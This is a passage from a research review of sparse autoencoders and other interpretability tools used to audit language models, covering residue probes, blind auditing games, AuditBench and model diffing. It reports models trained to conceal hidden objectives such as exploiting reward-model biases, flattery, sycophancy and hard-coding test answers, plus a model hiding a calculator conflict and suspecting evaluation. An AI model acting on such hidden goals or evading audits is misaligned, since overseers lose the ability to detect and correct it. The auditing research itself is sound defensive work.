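The team also repeated the two regressions from the dark-matter study on Gemma 2 9B. The clinical dictionaries had a smaller reconstruction error, and its direction and length were harder to predict from the activation. This supports the idea that linear error consists partly of concepts a dictionary could have learned with more capacity for the subject.

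The results for nonlinear error are less clear. The team reports a higher nonlinear share for the clinical dictionaries but describes their nonlinear error as smaller. The formula measures this share against the whole activation, so a higher value should mean more nonlinear error, even if the total error is smaller. The uniform format of the medical questions may also have made the activations easier to reconstruct. Training a dictionary on equally uniform questions about many subjects could test this.

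The team concludes that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features needed for its subject. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a dictionary could miss a rare concept and still explain almost as much of the variance. Still, the study supports including text about people when training a dictionary to search for social concepts.

O'Neill and colleagues cite a more direct example of a dictionary missing a social concept because of its training text. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries captured a chat model's refusals when trained on chats but not when trained on general text.

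### Concepts that need more than one direction

A dictionary gives each latent a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions.

A dictionary can cover the circle with one latent per day. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced. The Wednesday latent reconstructs "Wednesday" perfectly. A point on the circle halfway between Wednesday and Thursday is 25.7° from each, so if only one latent fires, 19% of the point's squared length is left in the residue. Letting both latents fire removes this error but makes the representation less sparse.

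*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how five dictionary designs handle such curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries mostly preserved the shapes but split them across many overlapping latents. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. An auditor who reads one of these latents sees a small region of the concept and may mistake it for the whole concept.

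A dictionary can split a curved concept across several latents without leaving any of it in the residue. All the dictionaries in Bhalla and colleagues' main analysis explained more than 85% of the variance, and an accurate reconstruction has to preserve the geometry. The researchers recovered some of the curved concepts by grouping latents according to which ones fire together or exclude each other. Grouping them by similar direction failed for days, colours and temperature, so the common practice of looking at an interesting latent's neighbours can miss the rest of the concept.

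The researchers' method also found a group of latents they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. An open search may therefore need to examine groups of latents as well as single ones.

The days of the week may not form one two-dimensional concept. Shi and colleagues describe an alternative explanation, in which a model produces a similar circle by compressing twelve related one-dimensional concepts.

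### Could graded emotions be such a case?

Emotions vary by degree and shade into one another, so a dictionary might split the range from irritation to rage into several latents. The axes of pleasantness and intensity that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appear in other models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that emotions form a rough circle along these axes, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes a similar layout for the same 171 emotions in a Gemma model without chat training.

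Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested for curvature in how models represent emotions. They gave Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions to Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and trained classifiers to separate each pair of emotions. They treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could separate them easily. The map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. They found modest curvature, but flat maps still approximated the arrangement well.

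None of these results shows what a dictionary does with graded emotions. It might break them up, which is plausible given the results for years and temperature but still a conjecture. The modest curvature suggests that a dictionary is more likely to split an emotion across several partial latents than to leave much of it in the residue. A researcher could test this with stories in which a character's anger rises in small steps, recording which latents fire at each step and how much of the change the reconstruction preserves.

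### Probing the residue

An auditor can test directly whether a dictionary has missed a named concept, such as embarrassment. The auditor collects passages with and without embarrassed characters, matched for subject and vocabulary, and computes the activation, reconstruction and residue for each passage. The auditor then trains separate probes on the activations, reconstructions and residues, and tests them on new passages.

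| Probe on the activation | Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the residue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | The dictionary missed the concept |
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary captured the concept incompletely |
| Works | Works | Fails | The dictionary captured the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model has no representation that this probe can read |

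The probe on the residue can't show by itself whether the dictionary has missed a concept. If embarrassment has strength 1 and its latent fires at 0.9, the residue still contains 0.1 of it. A probe may detect this easily if little else in the residue points the same way. The auditor would then report a missing concept although the dictionary has a good latent for it. A working probe on the reconstruction doesn't guarantee a recognisable latent either, because the information may be spread over dozens of latents.

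A study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues review, comes close to this test. Because the rules of chess determine the state of the board, the researchers knew what a model had to keep track of. Probes on the activations scored 0.98 at identifying facts about the board, while single latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.48. Rebuilding the board from several reliable latents per fact scored 0.85. The dictionaries made much of the information hard to find in any one latent, but the study didn't probe the unreconstructed residue, so the gap between the probes and the latents doesn't show how much information the reconstruction lost.

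An auditor who finds none of 50 named emotions in the residue could still be missing one that nobody thought to include. But the auditor could use named concepts to estimate how often the dictionary misses one. If probes on the activations detect 100 social concepts and the reconstruction loses 30 of them, the dictionary misses 30% of that sample. The share is probably higher for unnamed concepts, because people tend to think of common concepts first and dictionaries are more likely to have latents for common ones.

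To look for unnamed concepts, an auditor could train a second dictionary on the residue, as Engels and colleagues did, and search its latents for social content. But their second dictionaries left more than half of the variance in each kind of error unexplained, so the auditor would still have a residue to explain.

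## Blind audits and comparison with other search methods

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a model to hide something, and searchers who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers can then check what they find, which nobody could do for most of the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o. A failed search is also more informative than usual, because the organisers know there was something to find.

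### A model that tries to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The objective concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford University study. The study supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

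The chocolate is only a symptom of the hidden objective. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model does these odd things because it predicts that reward models will score them highly. The objective is partly social, since it depends on what a grader prefers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four human teams succeeded. Some interpretability tools could lead an auditor to the answer, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they did this by helping trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit.

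Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with transcoders in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the study found latents for reward-model biases just before the middle of the model, but not in later layers. These latents often fired on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model has written nothing at that point, so the latents can't be responding to chocolate in its answer. This suggests that training had linked the idea of reward-model bias to the assistant's role. Lindsey also co-authored the auditing game, so this was not a blind search.

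### Agents that replay the game

Language models can play the auditing game many times, because each run starts without knowledge of the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent a chat interface and tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

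The team found that interpretability and training-data search were both key to winning the game. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

The agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise two concerns about this result. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and it may fail on a concept that the model inferred from many documents, none of which states it directly. A developer can train an SAE on its own model's data, but this solves the first problem only if the incriminating documents are common enough. An outside auditor usually doesn't have the data.

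### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic's later audits used natural language autoencoders, which have no fixed set of latents. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), these autoencoders use an English description in place of the code, whereas someone has to label a dictionary's components after training.

The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

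loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The autoencoders in the study explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely reproduce the activation. The loss does not require these descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. Without this stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

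The two parts could also have developed a private code inside normal-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

### The auditing game without the training data

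The team then repeated the auditing game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder that they had trained on generic text without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs when it had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the natural language autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

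The SAE revealed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The descriptions sometimes mentioned the bias directly, and even the Oxford study. They didn't help the agent find many more of the odd habits, but mainly helped it connect a habit it had already noticed with its cause.

Some features of the test favoured the new method. The researchers trained both tools at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the reward-model latents. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When natural language autoencoders were trained at a later layer, their text mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

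A more basic difficulty is that the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It might recognise a chocolate recipe in an activation and supply the explanation from its own memory. The researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than an activation contains, and they describe the result as drawing out the target's latent knowledge. This matters to anyone claiming that the model was thinking about reward models at that token, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants a good hypothesis. The failure at the later layer is evidence against pure recall, but a better test would be to start the verbaliser from a version of Haiku that was not trained on the documents.

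When the agent could search the right data, it also did not need to read the model's internals, and the descriptions did not help. Given only the corpus that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately.

### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often produce false claims about the text. In one test, an autoencoder wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. False claims are usually close to the text's subject, and claims about the general theme are more often right than names or quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction scores improved.

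Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the text, which a reader can check. When a description is about the model suspecting a trick or feeling guilty, there may be nothing to check it against. A dictionary is less prone to this kind of error because its latents come from simple linear operations. Its labels can be wrong, but an auditor can check them by reading the passages that activate the latents. The two methods therefore work well together. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate analysis with dictionary latents confirmed this.

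*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces extensions that read several layers and tokens at once and make fewer false claims. The tests include detecting whether a hint misled the model and catching a fabrication that the model did not disclose. All the scores improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. As with SAEs, a reconstruction score is only a rough guide to how useful the tool is in an audit.

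The amount of computation required also limits the search. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. An SAE can process every token with much less computation, so it is better suited to scanning large amounts of text for passages to examine.

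### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single target can't show how well a method works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of the behaviours are social, such as always flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, and trying to make people emotionally attached to the model. Some targets learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents about it. The team then trained all the targets not to confess.

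An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each tool. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 52–58%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target.

SAEs did best on a target model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user asked about specific laws. The model had learned this behaviour from invented documents, and the team had used the milder of their two methods to stop it from disclosing the behaviour.

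| Tool added to the chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations | 14 |
| Prefilling, in which an auxiliary model writes openings for the target's answers | 15 |
| Text completion, in which the target continues plain text outside a chat | 15 |

The agent got a useful lead from the latents for AI governance and criticism of government systems, but it got better ones from other tools. Another target cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Latents for the input and output formats of programming problems were active in this target, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A dictionary can therefore contain the relevant concept without the searcher understanding why it matters.

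The SAE tool and its dictionary may also have been part of the problem. The tool ran 50 general prompts, listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, and discarded tokens where the latents had no common theme. This removes noise, but it could discard a token where one revealing latent fired among unrelated ones. The company Goodfire made the dictionary for the original Llama model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a Goodfire dictionary for the same layer and found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. Some of the missing latents might have helped an auditor looking for manipulation.

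Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models among five. A person working with an automated agent identified the three saboteurs and cleared the other two. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal themselves. The result is also for the whole audit, so it doesn't show what any single tool contributed.

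### What losing to probes does and doesn't settle

SAEs had already done worse than simpler methods on the 113 yes-or-no tasks and 500 concepts from 2025. One task was to decide whether a tweet expressed happiness, so the result covers at least one emotion. Peng and colleagues also cite a poor result from using SAEs to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge about biology. But researchers supplied the concept in all these tests, so the results can't show whether a dictionary would have helped an auditor of the Haiku variant think of reward-model bias.

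Blind audits test this more directly, and the results for dictionaries are disappointing. The generic SAE missed the central concept in the auditing game, and SAEs added little in AuditBench. Being able to list concepts without naming them first is therefore not enough, because the dictionary must contain the right concept and the auditor must recognise it in a long list. These results don't refute Peng and colleagues' argument, since the SAE trained on the target's own data did help, and better dictionaries or more capable agents might do better.

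### Language models that read the answers

An auditor may not need the target model's activations if a language model can read the target's answers and describe what is unusual about them. Dictionaries can also find what is unusual from the answers alone. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs texts through a separate reader model, records which of the reader's latents fire on each text, and compares how often each latent fires in two collections of texts. Because the dictionary decomposes the reader's activations, the method works on any model's answers.

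The study compared this method with asking a language model to note differences between pairs of answers and then summarise or cluster those differences. The table shows how many million tokens each method used.

| Comparison | Dictionary | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent models against other leading models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
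| One model with and without a notice that it is being tested or deployed | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The dictionary method used roughly two to eight times fewer tokens. The savings were largest when there were many models to compare, because the latents for each text had to be computed only once. These figures include only tokens used in the analysis, not the compute used to train the dictionary.

The researchers tested accuracy on collections with known differences. They scored the top five latents from 0 (unrelated to the true difference) to 1 (the same as it), and the scores averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Some matches were indirect. For example, the top latent for answers in an imaginative tone was about groups gathering to share stories. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as baseball rules in slang, among 990 others. The dictionary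 recovered the combinations, while the language model found them in only some of the ten random orderings of the texts. On real internet comments, the dictionary showed that offensive language tended to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and found much less difference. They compared answers to 1,000 real user prompts and tested each resulting hypothesis on 500 new ones, with

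frequency = (pairs where the hypothesis applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it names the right model) / (pairs where it applies)

The earlier study combined how often a hypothesis applies and how accurate it is when it does into one score, which can hide important differences. For example, one model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that its advice was harmful applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, or about 17 of 500, but it identified the right model in all of them. Its combined score would be about the same as that of a vague hypothesis that applies to every pair and is barely better than guessing.

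The two methods performed similarly on these measures, and a panel of language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The language-model method described behaviour at a more useful level. It reported that the risky model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, while one hypothesis from the dictionary was about connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the language-model method detected that the risky model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's. An auditor looking for social behaviour would probably learn more from the language-model method, and could use a dictionary when there is too much text for a language model to read. Language models judged most of the results in both studies, so it would be worth having people check the most important hypotheses.

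### Social concepts that only some methods found

The grader's bias in the Haiku variant is the clearest case of a social concept that one method found and a dictionary missed. Another AuditBench target gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped find this. The successful tool made the target write the user's next message. The target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

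Natural language autoencoders have also revealed a model's false belief about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of the user as a native Russian speaker well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English. This is strong evidence because the training data confirmed a hypothesis that came from the descriptions. They don't report searching the same conversations with a dictionary, which might also have found the false belief.

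The descriptions can also miss things. They suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. On the blackmail test, however, they showed signs of this suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even tokens next to where the model openly stated its suspicion sometimes had descriptions that didn't mention it.

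Kempf and colleagues tested both their methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption, because it never appeared explicitly in the answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their dictionary took only the finished answers as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on Gemma's own activations would have a latent for the user's gender.

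For searches aimed at emotions and beliefs, the most useful missing experiment is a direct comparison of three tools on models with hidden assumptions about these topics. The same auditor would use a dictionary trained on the target model's own data, a generic dictionary and a natural language autoencoder. The published auditing game results don't provide this comparison, because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different auditing agents. The experiment should also include unaltered models, to measure how often each tool leads the auditor to report an assumption that nobody planted.

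## Searches in models trained on narrow data

The models in the blind audits were trained on text of every kind, so nobody doubted that they had concepts of people. With a model trained on a single kind of data, an auditor may want to know whether it has any such concepts. There seems to be no published dictionary search for concepts of persons or minds in a model trained on non-social data. O'Neill and colleagues used clinical dictionaries, but their model was trained on general text. The closest studies are of models trained on old novels, board games and proteins.

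### A model trained on novels

The first version of *GPT and Prejudice* used a model trained only on Jane Austen. The later version described here adds nine other women writers of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. The 37 novels, six of them Austen's, contain about 7.6 million tokens, which is very little for a language model. The model has eight layers and 896-dimensional activations. It writes plausible period dialogue but loses coherence in longer passages.

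The researchers trained one SAE per layer on sentences from the same novels. The dictionaries ranged from 2,688 latents in the first two layers to 4,480 in the last three, with 50 latents active at a time. In the last layer, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the activation, so about 31% of the activation's squared length (1 − 0.83²) was outside the reconstruction's direction.

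To interpret the latents, the researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled each with one or more of eleven concepts: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. They kept only latents that fired on between 5 and 150 prompts. For each latent and concept, they computed

ΔP = P(latent fires | concept present) − P(latent fires | concept absent)

and dropped pairs where the difference was not positive. They then gave each latent the concept with the highest average precision, a score that is close to 1 if the latent fires most strongly on the prompts with that concept.

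Only 523 of the 29,568 latents passed the filter. The clearest one responded to men and scored 0.74. "Female" was the main concept for 121 latents and "male" for 74. Duty had fewer and weaker latents, and in the last layer some of them also responded to emotion or marriage. Class was marginal, although it is a major subject of the novels. The researchers say class was hard to capture in a short prompt, so the prompts may explain the weak result.

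The study provides little evidence of anything beyond word statistics. One prompt was "The girl", labelled "female", so a latent for the word "girl" would count as a latent for women. The labels also create some of the connections between concepts. "His wife" has the labels "marriage", "female" and "male", so a latent for "wife" would respond to all three. This makes the study's main finding, a stable cluster of gender, family and marriage, less informative.

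The scores are also low, with layer averages between 0.22 and 0.27. Ranking the prompts at random would score about 0.18 if the average prompt had two of the eleven labels, and choosing the best of eleven concepts for each latent raises the scores further. The study reports no comparison with a random network or with simple counts of which words occur together.

Many latents connected marriage with wealth and society, but few connected it with love. The researchers point out that this fits the way people thought about marriage at the time. But counting the words near "marriage" in the novels might show the same thing. A better test would check whether a duty latent fires on a scene in which a daughter gives up a suitor for her father's sake and no word for duty appears.

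### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a stricter test, since the right answers are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 dictionaries for each of two eight-layer models. One model was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million chess games between people. Both models received only lists of moves and had to infer the board position from them.

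The team scored the dictionaries in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detected each property of the board, such as a white knight on f3, and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they selected latents that indicated some property correctly at least 95% of the time, and predicted that property whenever any of its latents fired. The table gives the best scores for the positions of the pieces.

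| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be good even when coverage is poor. Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and three latents each fire on a separate set of 30 of these positions and on no others. Each latent alone has an F1 score of 0.46, but the three together score 0.95.

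The random networks did much worse than the trained ones, unlike in Heap and colleagues' experiments on ordinary language. This is probably because no single token in the list of moves gives the position of every piece.

Results also depend on the type of dictionary. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight types on an Othello model at the same sparsity, and their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. An auditor who uses only one type could easily conclude that the model lacks a concept when the dictionary simply missed it.

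### Traces of the players

Karvonen and colleagues scored only board properties they had listed in advance, and they acknowledge that the list may leave out important concepts. The list omits player skill, for example. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained probes to tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The models never received ratings as input, but the probes were 88.6% accurate on an eight-layer model and 90.5% accurate on a 16-layer one, compared with about 70% on random networks.

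Steering showed that this information can affect the moves. Karvonen built a direction for skill and added it to the larger model's activations. In games that started from 20 random moves, the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 17% to 43%. In ordinary games, subtracting the direction lowered the win rate from 70% to 12%.

A narrow model can therefore learn something about people even if its data never describes them. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating skill helps the model predict the next move. The direction may represent only the quality of play so far, without any concept of a player. Adding a single blunder to an otherwise strong game could help test this, because an estimate of the player's skill should change less than a measure of the most recent moves.

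The dictionary study seems to have used the same eight-layer chess model but didn't look for player skill. Its dictionaries might have missed skill anyway, because they covered the sixth layer and the skill probes worked best at the last. The chess and Othello models would be a useful test of open searches. An auditor who wasn't told about the players should find skill in the chess model but not in the Othello model, whose training games were random.

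Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves, including mistakes, is an even better place to look for such concepts. It receives rating bands for both players because the combination of their skill levels affects how people play (*Maia-2*, 2024). In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks. They studied positions where the model blundered when given a low rating and chose the best move when given a high one.

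Amplifying latents for a relevant chess concept, such as a threatened piece, raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random latents raised it only to 16.3%. Probes detected the concepts almost equally well at every rating, so when the model imitates a novice, it still represents threats that the novice would overlook. These findings don't show that the model represents the novice as having overlooked them, which would be closer to a concept of another mind.

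All 172 concepts in the study describe the board, and Jiao and colleagues report no latents for a player's traits or intentions. Several of their choices made such latents harder to find. They selected the dictionaries that best matched 93 board properties and left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which would have been the best examples of haste. They also gave both players the same rating in every experiment, so a latent for facing a much weaker opponent would have been unlikely to fire. No dictionary study of a game-playing model seems to have searched for intentions.

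### Proteins and unexplained latents

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Most people can't interpret these sequences by reading them, so Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared latents with Swiss-Prot, a database that marks known regions and functions of proteins. They trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents for each of the six layers of ESM-2 8M, a small protein model, and counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5.

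The researchers calculated precision by counting amino acids but recall by counting regions. One latent fires on only two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, and its recall by region is 100% because it fires in every region of this type in the test set. Its recall by amino acid would be 1.1%.

At most, 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept, and 143 of the 433 concepts had a match. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no latent matched any of the biological concepts, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids.

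Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the latents matched anything in Swiss-Prot. Some of the others represent real patterns that the database lacks, such as a spiral structure that occurs in proteins with different functions. *InterPLM* also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet example proteins with their database entries and had it describe 1,200 latents, then predict how strongly each would fire on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and the correlation depended little on how well a latent matched Swiss-Prot.

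Other studies suggest that missing annotations are a poor guide to what a latent means. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as of 2025, a major database listed only about 350 short functional patterns. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found latents that were useful for prediction but had no known function, and suggest that these latents may reflect unknown biological mechanisms.

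The size of the model matters too. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found matching latents for about half of the known concepts (233 of 476) in a model with 3 billion parameters, but for only 72 to 95 in a model with 8 million. The dictionaries were the same size, so the difference probably comes from the models.

Protein models are unlikely to have learned about people, but an auditor of any narrow model, including a DNA model such as Evo 2, could also face many unexplained latents. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 alive latents match no known concept, and the auditor examines a random 300 of those 8,000 and finds none about people. The true share could still be about 1%, or 80 latents. This estimate also assumes that the auditor would recognise such a latent, but in a chess model, for example, a latent for impatience might look like an odd collection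 of pawn moves.

One solution is to compare the unexplained latents with facts about the people who produced the data. For chess, these could include ratings, time left on the clock and whether the player had just lost another game. The auditor would check whether a latent predicts any of these facts better than the board position alone does. With 8,000 latents and 20 facts, about 1,600 of the 160,000 comparisons would pass a 1% significance test by chance, so the auditor would have to confirm any apparent matches on new games.

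### What a negative report should include

A report that a narrow model has no concepts of people is useful only if readers can tell what the search could have found. The table lists the minimum information they need for this.

| Subject | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Which layers the auditor searched and which they skipped | A concept may be clear in only some layers, like skill in the chess models |
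| Text | What text trained the model and the dictionary, what text the auditor used to test latents, and how often people appear in each | Under the frequency rule, a concept that is rare in the dictionary's training text probably has no latent |
| Alive latents | How many there were in each dictionary, how many the auditor examined, and how many remained unexplained | An unexplained latent could still concern people |
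| Residue | The share of variance left unexplained, and whether probes found named social concepts in it | The model may represent a concept that the dictionary failed to learn |
| Controls | Results for random networks and for models known to contain social concepts | Readers need to know how many finds to expect by chance and how many real concepts the search misses |

The most important control is a model where the search should succeed. The auditor could train several copies of the narrow model, with conversations in 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the training text, and run the same search on each. The auditor should first use probes to confirm that a copy has learned the social concepts. If the search finds them only in the 1% copy, then finding nothing in the original model is weak evidence that it didn't learn such concepts from a few stray passages. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which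 should judge the latents, since an auditor who expects to find social concepts may read them into ambiguous passages.

To use invented figures, a careful negative report might state that the auditor searched four layers, examined all 40,000 alive latents and found none that responded to anger, friendship or 48 other named concepts. It would also state that 6,000 latents remained unexplained, that the dictionaries missed 20% of the variance, and that the same search had detected social concepts only when conversations made up at least 0.1% of the training text. These results would support the claim that the model probably has no prominent representation of the named concepts in those layers, but not the claim that it has no concepts of people.
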